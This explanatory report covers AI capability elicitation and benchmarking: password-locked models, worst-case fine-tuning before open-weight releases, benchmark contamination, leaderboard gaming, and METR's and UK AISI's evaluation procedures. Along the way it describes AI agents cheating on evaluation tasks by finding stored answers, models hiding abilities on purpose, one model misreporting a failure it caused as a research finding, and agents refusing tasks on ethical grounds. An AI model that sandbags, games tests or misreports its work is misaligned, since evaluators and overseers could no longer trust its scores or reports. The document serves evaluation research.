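| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | No | Part of BIG-Bench Hard | – | 10 points |

Oak gained far more from the demonstration than from the password, so the training did more than remove the password lock. It may have taught the model how to handle the puzzles, or drawn out ability that the password did not. Training Llama on one programming example raised its score on the BIG-Bench Hard tasks by 10 points, as much as training it on those tasks directly. A programming example can't have taught Llama much about those tasks, so the original test probably understated its ability, even though nobody had hidden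 any of it.

All the gains measured after a demonstration are probably somewhat too large, because the team picked the epoch with the biggest improvement on the test. Picking the best of several prompt templates introduces the same bias. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided testing on the training problems by using 30% of each dataset for elicitation and a separate 20% for scoring.

A control model that lacks only the skill being tested rarely exists for a large model, but a developer can make one by removing relevant material from the pre-training data. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites work in which researchers removed text about biological hazards. The resulting model was over ten times more resistant to learning the related capabilities through fine-tuning than models with safeguards added after pre-training. This fits the idea that teaching a model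 a new skill takes much more training than uncovering one it already has.

### How far locked models resemble ordinary ones

A password-locked model has a simple rule for when to perform badly. An ordinary model might fail because of an unfamiliar format, a missing intermediate step or a weak association between two facts, and no single change would fix all of these. Greenblatt and colleagues also gave their models extra training on the strong behaviour, which probably made it easier to elicit. They expect ordinary hidden abilities to need more examples, and consider their results less informative about accidental failures than about deliberate concealment.

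The experiments may also make reinforcement learning look more effective than it is. The weak models had learned to imitate the strong ones, so their answers, though usually poor, were attempts at the task and occasionally right. A model that never attempts a task properly would produce fewer good answers for reinforcement learning to reinforce.

It is unclear whether a model that concealed an ability for reasons of its own would be harder to unlock. Taylor and colleagues suggest that it could adapt to resist elicitation but might reveal its strategy in its written reasoning. Both of their locked models came from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and all their tests had clear right answers.

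If a method can't unlock a password-locked model, testers have little reason to trust it on an ordinary one. Success is weaker evidence, since it shows only that the method can recover one kind of hidden ability. A low score after well-designed fine-tuning is still better evidence of inability than one from prompting alone, because the tester has tried a method that works in cases where prompts fail.

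### Worst-case tests before a release

OpenAI applied this approach to gpt-oss-120b before releasing it in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) examined how dangerous a skilled attacker could make the model in biology and cybersecurity. Earlier open-weight releases had mostly reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues instead produced versions that no longer refused and had extra training in each field. They assumed an attacker who had expertise, suitable data and millions of dollars for computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

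They compared the results with those of OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged to be below its "High" capability level. In biology, a model at that level can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. They also compared the results with those of three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, to see how much the release would add to what was already available.

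In biology, the modified model scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four tests and lower on the others. It was generally the strongest of the open-weight models, though often by a small margin. On one test, the released version had scored zero because it refused to answer, so its score did not measure its knowledge. The modified version passed the expert baseline on the same test. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the absence of refusals and the use of a web browser, which means much of it did not come from newly taught knowledge.

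Cybersecurity training had little effect. Scores on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error, and every model scored 0% on simulated network attacks unless it received hints. The original model had not refused these tasks, so training could not raise its scores by removing refusals. It failed mostly because of general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or abandoning promising approaches. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach the "High" level in either field, and the company released the weights.

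Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have reached the model's maximum capability, because their training data was limited and their scaffolds were simple. They also didn't fine-tune the other open-weight models, so they underestimated what those could do. This makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was, which strengthens the conclusion that it added little risk. However, it leaves the combined risk from all these models uncertain.

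METR (2025) reviewed the method before the release and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI adopted nine. METR judged that OpenAI had carried out five of the six recommendations it considered urgent and partly addressed the sixth, a request for clear criteria for the "High" level. OpenAI said that it had set thresholds for biology in advance but did not disclose them, so outsiders can't check how close the model came to them.

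During the review, OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could implement in 14 business days, and METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve METR's published account. METR notes that the study left out better-resourced actors. A biology company, for example, might retrain the model extensively for legitimate purposes and release the result for others to build on.

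In July 2026, Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling, an open-weight model with 975 billion parameters. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes a fine-tuning study of Inkling's worst-case capabilities, alongside internal tests and reviews by four outside organisations, and credits OpenAI with the framework. According to its *Inkling Model Card* (2026), the company also tested versions of the model with refusals suppressed to estimate hidden abilities. It concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

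Running Inkling at full precision takes at least two terabytes of graphics memory, so most people can't fine-tune it locally. Its developer also offers fine-tuning as a paid service, which requires less hardware from users but lets the company monitor them and withdraw access.

Both developers relied heavily on comparisons with models that were already public. Wallace and colleagues warn that small increases across a series of releases could add up to a dangerous level. Thinking Machines Lab calls a finding that a model doesn't advance dangerous capabilities "important but not sufficient". An absolute ceiling would address this problem, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says it is still unclear how to estimate one rigorously for a model that others can alter.

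## What benchmarks add, and where they mislead

A tester who changes the prompt, the scaffold or the weights needs a test to tell whether the change helped, and usually uses a benchmark. Researchers share benchmarks so that they can compare models and, as *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) explains, treat each one as representing a task or ability.

### What a fixed test adds

A benchmark asks every model the same questions, so a tester can't choose prompts that make one model look bad. The scoring rule is fixed too, so a tester who likes a model can't score it more leniently. Most benchmarks also have enough questions that chance affects the result much less than in a five-prompt spot check.

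A benchmark is also repeatable, which lets outsiders check a developer's claims. Epoch AI compared eight models' published scores on GPQA Diamond, the science test, with the results of its own runs:

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | 2.6 |
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | 3.2 |
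| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | 3.2 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | 2.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | 2.8 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | 2.7 |

None of the differences between the published scores and Epoch AI's was statistically significant, and Epoch AI concludes that systematic exaggeration is rare. The standard errors were large enough that only a gap of about four to six points would have counted as significant. Mistral's published score came from a third party that the company endorsed. Of the other seven published scores, six were higher than Epoch AI's, and the average difference was 1.1 points. That difference could reflect slight optimism or chance, but it is too small to affect most comparisons.

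The check covers one model per developer, none newer than 2025, on a multiple-choice test that is simple to run. Scores on agentic tests are harder to reproduce. Reiter (2025) reports that Alejandro Cuadron ran OpenAI's o1 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair problems, and got a much lower score than OpenAI had reported. According to Reiter, OpenAI had adjusted the test in a way that "could perhaps be justified" but made comparisons with other systems meaningless.

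### Leaked questions

Rerunning a benchmark doesn't reveal contamination, the presence of test questions or close copies of them in a model's training data. If a model has memorised the answers to a share c of the questions and succeeds on the rest with probability p, its expected score is

score = c + (1 − c) × p

A model that would solve 60% of fresh questions, but has memorised the answers to a fifth of the test, scores 68%, and repeating the test will give about the same score.

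Contamination is hard to avoid because researchers publish benchmarks on the internet, where developers collect much of their training text. Statisticians had advised locking test sets in a vault, but machine learning practitioners, in the words of *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, "put them on the internet for everyone to use freely." Even if developers filter out the original questions, they may miss translations, rewordings and forum posts that discuss the answers.

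Developers can also tune a model to a popular test by training it on many problems of the same kind, without using the test's own questions. The model does get better at those problems. But readers usually look at the score as a sign of some broader ability, and it is misleading only when they use it that way.

One defence against memorisation is to use questions written after the model's training ended, but that protection ends once the questions can enter the next model's training data. Another is to keep the questions private. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes private evaluators as organisations that hide some or all of their evaluation process. Private questions are less likely to be memorised, but outsiders can't inspect them and have to trust whoever holds them.

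FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark from Epoch AI, showed how trust in a benchmark can fail. According to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), OpenAI paid for its creation, and the two organisations kept their partnership secret until OpenAI announced its o3 model with a record score on the test. OpenAI's promise not to train on the questions was only verbal. This doesn't prove that OpenAI trained on them, but people who read the o3 announcement did not know to ask whether it had.

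Testing a closed model on private questions means sending them to the developer's servers. Testers can avoid this with an open-weight model by running it on their own hardware, but the largest models require hardware that few testers have.

### Saturated tests and wrong answer keys

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close together that it can no longer separate them reliably. On a 198-question test, scores of 95% and 97% differ by four questions. Live in the Future reports on a study presented at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in which nearly half of 60 benchmarks were saturated. Private benchmarks saturated about as often as public ones. Hiding the questions prevents models from memorising them, but not from getting better at the task.

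Errors in a test's answer key can make its scores uninformative well below 100%. If a tenth of the answers in the key are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score about 90%, and one that scores 97% has probably learned some of the errors. In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse reviewed the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, an expert-level benchmark, and estimated that published research directly contradicted the answers to 29% of them. Developers kept using the benchmark, and more than 60% of its mentions in that year's release announcements came after the review.

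Epoch AI has begun to grade benchmarks. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that it reviewed eight in one round and rated one "Verified" and three "Flawed". It could not reach a verdict on the other four because too little information about them had been published.

### Which scores developers show

*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026), the source of the figures on Humanity's Last Exam, records every benchmark that 11 developers mentioned when announcing models in 2025. It covers 231 benchmarks and 139 releases, 94 of them open-weight. Of the benchmarks, 63.2% were used by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in only one release. Even the most popular, the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements. A reader comparing two new models will therefore often find few tests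 that both developers reported.

A developer can make its model appear better than an equally good one by choosing which scores to publish. If the two models are tested on 20 benchmarks, each will come out ahead on about ten. Either developer can then publish accurate scores from only the benchmarks where its own model won.

The data can't show how often developers do this deliberately. Baack and colleagues didn't see the results that developers left out, and a benchmark may appear only once because it is new or suits only one kind of model. They also looked at announcements, not the longer technical reports, which may contain more scores, but most people read the announcements. Benchmark preferences differed between groups. GPQA Diamond was the most popular benchmark among Western developers and eighth among Chinese ones. LiveCodeBench, a programming test, ranked first for open-weight models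 and 14th for closed ones.

Developers also disagreed about what the tests measure. Only 53.7% of the releases that used LiveCodeBench presented it as a programming test. Other developers listed it under reasoning or agents, and xAI at one point listed it under "Cost-efficient Intelligence". Developers often present GPQA Diamond as a test of general knowledge or reasoning, though 90% of its questions are on chemistry and physics.

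### The Llama 4 that people couldn't download

Chatbot Arena, run by LMArena, has no fixed questions. Visitors type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. From the votes, the leaderboard estimates a rating R for each model. The chance that voters prefer model A to model B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

so a lead of 100 points means that A wins 64% of the time. The method gives models new prompts every day, which makes memorisation less of a problem, and it measures qualities such as clarity that a multiple-choice test ignores. But it rewards whatever voters like.

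When Meta released the open-weight Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, an "experimental chat version" of the model took second place on the leaderboard with a rating of 1417, just behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. The weights that people could download were not the ones that earned this rating. Willison missed the phrase "experimental chat version" in Meta's announcement when he first reported the ranking in *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, and he then added a correction.

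LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's contests. The Decoder (2025) noted that the model's answers were consistently longer than usual, with more formatting and frequent emoticons. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena also changed its policies.

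LMArena ranked the released version below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, most of which had been out for some time. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* quotes a user who found it in 32nd place. *The Benchmark Trap* reports that Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, later said in an interview that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

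Other tests of Maverick were more reliable. Its published GPQA Diamond score was 2.8 points above the one Epoch AI measured, the largest gap of the eight but within the margin of error. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks it 15th of 101 models at its release, on an index that combines many benchmarks. Someone who downloaded Maverick, tried a few prompts and found it disappointing for a model ranked second on the leaderboard would have been right to trust the prompts over the ranking.

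### The dispute over private testing

Meta had also tested many versions before choosing one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed about two million contests between 243 models and found that some developers could test unreleased models on Chatbot Arena and publish only the result they preferred. Meta tested 27 private versions there in the month before Llama 4 came out, and Google tested 10 between January and March. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and they disclose this.

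Picking the highest of several measured ratings inflates the result, just as picking the best prompt template does. To measure this effect, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small open-weight model. One scored 1052 points and the other 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

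LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error. That is true, but a developer can exploit this kind of noise by submitting many copies and keeping the highest score.

The sides disagree more about the size of the benefit. Singh and colleagues also simulated private testing but reported two inconsistent gains, about 100 points from 10 versions and about 50 points from 20. LMArena objected that the result depends on how much the simulated versions differ, and that the researchers chose this amount arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes, and said the gain shrinks as new votes come in.

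The experiment with identical copies suggests a figure in between. Each rating had a margin of error of about 21 points, or a standard error of about 11. By the formula for the best of several templates, the top-rated of 27 equally good models measured with this much error would be rated about 21 points too high. That is enough to pass several rivals, but a 21-point lead corresponds to winning only 53% of contests. Luck of this size can't easily explain a fall from second place to 32nd, so most of Meta's advantage probably came from submitting a model that suited the voters better.

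Fresh votes remove the luck from a rating, but not the advantage a developer gains by choosing the version voters prefer. LMArena considers this advantage legitimate because it thinks a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. For someone choosing an open-weight model, it is legitimate only if the version they can download is the one that won and they share the voters' preferences.

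Singh and colleagues also argue that the leaderboard gives closed developers more data to tune with. They estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the contest data, while 83 open-weight models shared 29.7%. In one experiment, raising the share of such data in a model's fine-tuning from 0% to 70% increased its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 similar prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena replied that a language model judges ArenaHard, so the result is weak evidence about human voters.

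LMArena also objected to a figure of 8.8% for open models and gave its own as 40.9%. Singh and colleagues count fully open-source models, at 8.9%, separately from open-weight ones. Together the two groups come to 38.6%, which is much closer to LMArena's figure.

LMArena denied favouring large companies, saying that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and applied to everyone. But it promised to mark retired models clearly. It also said that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would label the released model's rating "provisional" until that model had collected 2,000 new votes.

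### How far open models are behind closed ones

Many people use benchmarks to estimate how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. A 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks, with about 110 data points, put open models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones.

The method sets a series of thresholds for each benchmark, usually every five percentage points. The gap at each threshold is the time between the first closed model crossing it and the first open model crossing it. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview, released on 12 September 2024, was the first model to cross several thresholds. DeepSeek R1 crossed some of the same ones on 20 January 2025, so the gap at each of those is 4.3 months. The analysis assigns each gap to the date of the open model's release, because the length of the gap is unknown until then.

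The gap may be larger on private tests because contamination and tuning raise open models' public scores more than those of closed models. This is the obvious explanation and it fits the data, but there are others.

Faulty hosting can make an open model cross a benchmark threshold late, or not at all. Evaluators with secret questions often avoid Chinese developers' own services and use outside hosts that promise not to keep the data. Some of those hosts run open models badly, and the evaluators may not notice. Evaluators who use public questions have less reason to avoid the developer's own service.

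The public and private tests also differ in content. All three benchmarks that the analysis classed as reasoning tests were private, so a weakness in reasoning would look the same as contamination. Some "private" tests were also not entirely secret. OpenAI had access to FrontierMath, which could have raised closed models' scores and made the gap look larger than it was.

Missing data adds more uncertainty. If a benchmark's operators didn't test the first open model that could have passed a threshold, the measured lag between closed and open models is too long. The analysts used Claude Opus 4.7 to decide which crossings to exclude for this reason, and overrode some of its decisions. Many of the older scores came from the models' developers. Benchmark operators also tend to test more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances to cross a threshold early by luck.

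*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives a much smaller estimate. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337 on an index from Artificial Analysis. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

For DeepSeek R1, the two methods agree. Raschka's lag for it is 130 days, the same 4.3 months. They diverge elsewhere for several reasons:

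- Raschka looks only at a model's overall score, while the threshold method counts every gap that the model closes. Suppose the best open score on a test jumps from 30% to 50%, and four different closed models had reached 35%, 40%, 45% and 50% ten, eight, six and four months earlier. The threshold method records an average gap of seven months. Judged by its final score, the open model is four months behind.
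- Raschka uses one index that combines several tests, so a strength on one can make up for a weakness on another. The threshold method treats the benchmarks separately.
- The 93 days describe one leading model on one day, while the estimates in months are smoothed averages over many releases. They also date from earlier in the year, before Kimi K3.1 Pro came out.
- The 93 days include the 29 days since Kimi's weights became public. On the day of release, which is when the threshold method stops its clock, the lag was 64 days.

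None of these figures is the true gap. They all compare public releases, so they leave out any stronger models that developers haven't released. Open models can also lag by three months on a combined index but by longer on particular skills, such as the six to seven months that Epoch AI found in cybersecurity. And a lag in months doesn't measure how much worse the open model is, because that depends on how fast closed models improved during those months.

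### When benchmarks tie and real work doesn't

In October 2026, Epoch AI also tested six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) defines a score as the share of items on a marking scheme that the work met, and says that only 100% would make it safe to hand the task over. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 65% each.

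The models may have met the easier requirements first, so meeting 65% of the requirements doesn't mean they were 65% of the way to doing the job. GPT-6 Astra, for instance, had to run a small experiment on other language models. It set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, and reported those failures as a key finding about what those models could do.

Epoch AI repeated the exercise in November with Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which roughly tie at the top of its benchmark index. But on the staff's tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65%. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in that round met the employee standard on any task.

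A handful of tasks from one employer can't establish that Fable 5.2 is better at office work in general, and some of the 17 points may reflect chance or the graders' taste. But an index is likely to miss some differences, because benchmark designers prefer tasks that are easy to mark, and Hong and colleagues found that models did worse on open-ended work that required judgement.

A combined score can also hide differences between its component benchmarks. Lee breaks down Epoch AI's index for an earlier pair of models in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering.

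## A step-by-step procedure for capability elicitation

A benchmark score treats all failed tasks alike. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, on the UK AI Security Institute's work, points out that a pass rate alone can't show whether more engineering would let the model solve more tasks. METR's March 2024 guidelines therefore have the evaluator read the failures, work out which ones a later user could easily fix, and give the model credit for those.

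In *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024), Beth Barnes, METR's founder, explained to Filan how an evaluation differs from a benchmark. Barnes uses "evaluation" to mean a protocol that covers the tasks and also specifies which faults to remove before the test and which signs of a bad measurement to look for afterwards.

### METR's guidelines as an algorithm

METR designed the procedure so that the evaluator doesn't have to do all of the possible elicitation first. The evaluator needs two separate sets of tasks, a development set for improving the set-up and a test set for the final score. METR wrote the guidelines with agents in mind, but most of the steps also suit simpler tests:

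1. Do basic elicitation. Fine-tune the model at least enough to follow instructions and use tools. Give it the best scaffold available, with room to reason, a command line and a way to manage long tasks.
2. Run the model on the development set and read the failures.
3. Sort them into spurious failures, real failures and tradeoffs.
4. Work on the most important causes, then return to step 2.
5. Stop when the stopping rule allows it.
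6. Run the model on the test set, and repair any spurious failures that appear there.
7. Check the results for red flags.
8. Put a reference model through the same procedure.
9. Write a report, and declare that no easy large improvement is known.

The evaluator can check the first step by testing whether the new model follows instructions and uses its tools at least as reliably as models of the previous generation. If it doesn't, the evaluator should suspect the set-up and do more basic work before interpreting the scores. If there are several versions of the model or the scaffold, the evaluator should use the strongest.

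### Three types of failure

The table gives METR's three types, with examples from its lists:

| Type | How to recognise it | Examples | On the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | An easy fix exists and would work on almost any task | A bug cuts off the instructions; the model refuses on ethical grounds; it does half the task and suggests that someone else finish | Repair it |
| Real | There is no obvious fix | The model misunderstands a difficult technical concept; it can't use information from earlier in a long task | Leave it |
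| Tradeoff | A fix for this task might do harm on others | The model checks every step and runs out of tokens; it uses one tool too often | Repair it, or leave it after trying to fix it on the development set |

The same symptom can fall under any of the three types of failure. Suppose an agent keeps running out of tokens. If it always underestimates how many it needs, one standing instruction could correct this, and the failure is spurious. If its estimates are sometimes too high and sometimes too low, no such instruction would help, and METR counts the failure as real. If it runs out because it checks its work thoroughly, the failure is a tradeoff, since telling it to check less might cause mistakes elsewhere.

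METR suggests some practical signs that a failure is spurious. An attentive person with no special knowledge of the subject should be able to spot it in the model's habits, and it should occur several times, mostly in the same direction. Missing knowledge can also be spurious, as when a model doesn't know today's date and needs one extra line in every prompt. A hint that helps with only one task doesn't qualify, because adding it would mean doing part of that task for the model.

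For a spurious failure on the test set, the evaluator can fix the fault and rerun the task, correct the mistake and let the model continue, or count the run as a success. Machine learning evaluations don't usually allow adjustments after seeing the test, but METR justifies this exception on the grounds that these faults reveal little about the model and that others could easily remove them later. The exception is safe only if the repair is general, because adding a hint about a task after reading its failed run leaks part of the answer.

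The result depends heavily on whether the developer is honest in sorting real failures from spurious ones. A developer that wants a low score, so that it can release a model without extra safeguards, has a reason to call spurious failures real, while one that wants to impress customers has a reason to do the opposite. METR therefore asks for a written summary of every failed test run, which an outsider can check against the transcript.

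### When to stop

Before stopping, the evaluator must repair every known spurious failure on the development set. The evaluator must also have either addressed every major type of failure, or addressed the five biggest causes and found that new types keep emerging as the old ones disappear.

"Addressed" means a good-faith attempt, so a real failure may persist after it has been addressed. Suppose the five biggest causes of failure are poor choice of tools, lost information, weak statistics, misread error messages and giving up too early. An evaluator who has worked on all five may move on to the test set if the agent now fails for new reasons. The rule keeps the work finite, but it requires only effort, so an unskilled team could satisfy it with five poor attempts.

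The guidelines' rule also doesn't settle how large a token budget to allow. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends reporting a score as a lower bound if it is still rising at the largest budget tested. It cites tests by the UK institute on simulated computer networks, where raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still improving at 100 million.

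An evaluator can often draw this curve from existing runs by counting, for each smaller budget, every run that hadn't finished within that budget as a failure. When METR did this in November 2025 for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which had 32 million tokens per attempt, it found only modest gains beyond 5 million, so raising the budget further was unlikely to change the result much.

### Red flags, a reference model and a declaration

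Some patterns in the results suggest a bad measurement. METR gives the example of an agent that scores 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10 on six runs of one task. Such uneven scores may mean that the instructions have two reasonable readings, that the software sometimes crashes, or that a lucky guess can earn a high score. Success rates should also fall as tasks get harder. Failures on easy tasks point to poor elicitation, and successes on very hard ones may mean that guessing works.

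A much higher score on the development set than on the test set suggests overfitting, meaning that the repairs suited the particular tasks the evaluator practised on. METR recommends also testing a version with fewer adjustments, in case the later ones made the agent worse at other tasks. Exclusions and reruns are suspect if they lower the total score, because their purpose is to remove faults that held the model back.

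High scores need checking as well, because the model may have memorised the task. METR asks for specific evidence of memorisation beyond a surprisingly good result, such as long verbatim passages from a known solution, or a high score from an agent that otherwise seems to understand the task poorly.

Next, the evaluator applies the whole procedure to a reference model whose abilities are well known. METR suggested GPT-4, which was a natural choice in early 2024. If the reference model scores far below its known abilities, the procedure has missed something and has probably missed it in the new model too. METR also listed an optional, harder test of the same kind that uses a password-locked model.

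The report then explains why the agent failed to get full marks on each test run where it fell short, and discusses every red flag. Its writers declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that any safety margin they have added for future improvements is large enough. METR doesn't ask them to prove that no improvement exists. Another team might try 100 strategies and find one that works within a week, and the declaration would still have been honest.

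Others can test the declaration later by trying to beat the score. Barnes told Filan that before GPT-4's release, METR's evaluators had forecast how quickly the public would get more out of the model than they had. The public then discovered less than the evaluators expected. That result is encouraging, but it covers only one old model, and Barnes also said that there was no good evidence of upper bounds on what models can do.

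### Informed guesses, and what METR does now

METR called these recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only." It based them on its experience of which failures further work tended to fix. It had not yet run a full evaluation by this method, or tested whether the three types of failure behave differently in practice. METR's *Resources* describes the collection containing the guidelines as version 0.1 and a "beta". METR estimates that an experienced small team could do this much elicitation within a month, and warns that misclassifying failures can raise or lower the score.

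METR does not appear to have published a formal revision, but its routine has changed. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, last updated in May 2026, describes how METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. The evaluators choose a scaffold and repair spurious failures on a small development set, then run each task in a larger test set six times, for a total of about 1,000 runs. They check whether the model had enough tokens, and human reviewers examine runs that may involve cheating. The process takes at least one to two weeks. The description does not mention fine-tuning or the rule about five causes.

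The procedure checks for cheating, such as finding a stored answer instead of doing the task, because this problem has become more prominent since 2024. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a monitoring model flagged 27 of 385 runs, and reviewers confirmed 14 as cheating. Counting those 14 runs as failures lowered the estimated time horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes.

The effect was larger in later models. According to OpenAI, the same correction reduced METR's estimate for GPT-5.4 from about 13 hours to 6. For GPT-5.6 Sol, eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure. If cheating counts as success, the estimate is more than 270 hours, which is outside the range where METR trusts its test. An evaluator who reads only the failed runs would miss the cheating in runs scored as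 successes.

The guidelines are stricter about correcting false successes than false failures. They allow the evaluator to change and rerun a task that seems too easy only if there is a clear bug or new human attempts show that the task has become easier. Otherwise, a developer that wanted a low score could dismiss inconvenient successes. METR later addressed the same worry by marking down only unambiguous cheating and publishing the estimate with and without the correction.

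METR has also begun to run out of suitable tasks, and sorting failures cannot establish an upper bound when the model passes most of the tasks. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper bound from them. For Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and used 10 business days of access for a few tests of its own. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

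### The UK institute's protocol

UK AISI published its protocol in July 2025, after two months of standardising how its own teams ran elicitation experiments. The protocol focuses more on testing whether a particular technique works than METR's guidelines do, which are mainly about bringing one model close to its best performance.

Researchers need a baseline to measure the effect of an elicitation technique. If a model scores 58% with a prompt that tells it to plan, they can't tell whether planning helped until they run the same tasks without that prompt. Under the protocol, researchers also choose the type of analysis and run a pilot study, a small trial that can expose broken tasks or missing logs before the expensive runs begin.

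Preventing data leakage means keeping the final test's tasks out of anything that shaped the set-up, including training data and worked examples in the prompt. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a group of governments that includes the UK, calls tuning on the scored tasks one of the commonest and most consequential mistakes in elicitation. It recommends a three-way split:

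- two to five tasks for exploring how the model behaves
- 70–80% of the tasks for tuning
- 20–30% for the final score, which nobody looks at until the tuning is finished

METR does the opposite, using a small development set and a larger test set. The Network says its percentages are a rule of thumb and that the absolute number of tasks matters more. With 50 tasks, the Network's split would leave only 10 to 15 for the final score, enough to detect only a very large difference. An evaluator with so few tasks would do better to follow METR's proportions.

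UK AISI's researchers report negative results as well as positive ones so that their colleagues don't repeat failed experiments. A record of failures also shows how many prompts a team tried, which readers need to know to judge how much luck contributed to the best score.

In its protocol, UK AISI explains how to find and fix egregious failures, which overlap with what METR calls spurious failures, and asks researchers to try every prompting technique that might help. It treats the more intuitive parts of elicitation as evolving norms. UK AISI also uses elicitation to represent attackers with different levels of technical skill, subject knowledge and access to computing power. METR's guidelines describe a single moderate level of effort, so the UK approach is better suited to showing how much an attacker's resources matter.

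### An invented example

In this invented example, an evaluator has finished working on the development set and runs an open-weight agent once on each of 100 test tasks. The agent passes 31. The evaluator reads the other 69 transcripts and sorts them as follows.

| Type | Failures | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | 24 | The scaffold cut off the instructions (11), the agent stopped to ask for permission (8), or a wrongly set time limit ended the run (5) |
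| Tradeoff | 10 | The agent checked every step and ran out of tokens |
| Real | 35 | The agent misunderstood a technical point or lost track of earlier results |

The evaluator repairs the three faults and reruns the 24 tasks. The agent passes 15, which brings the score to 31 + 15 = 46. If the evaluator had skipped the reruns and counted all 24 as successes, which METR's guidelines allow, the score would have been 31 + 24 = 55.

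| Score | What it means | When to report it |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | What the agent did in the original set-up, faults included | To someone who will use that set-up unchanged |
| 46 | What it did once the general faults were gone | As the main estimate of its capability in this scaffold |
| 55 | What it would have scored if every spurious failure had hidden a success | As a cautious figure for a safety decision when reruns are too expensive |

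Nine of the 24 tasks were too hard for the agent even in working order, so 55 overstates what the evaluator has shown it can do. But the count could also be higher. It would be 65 if the evaluator had treated tradeoffs as spurious, and fine-tuning might turn some of the real failures into passes. A safety evaluator would therefore still need to add a margin. If the level of concern were 80, even 65 would be well below it, and the evaluator might skip the reruns. If it were 50, the difference between 46 and 55 would matter a great deal, and so would the ordinary margin of error of about 10 points.

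The score of 46 is slightly biased upwards because the evaluator reran failed tasks but not the 31 the agent had passed, so luck could raise the score but not lower it. Running all 100 tasks afresh in the repaired set-up would remove this bias, at about four times the cost. A cheaper check is to rerun 20 of the real failures with nothing changed. If two pass, about one rerun in ten succeeds by luck, which could account for about two of the 15 new passes.

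The evaluator also has to read the 31 successful runs. If the agent had found a leaked answer in four of them, all three scores would fall by four.

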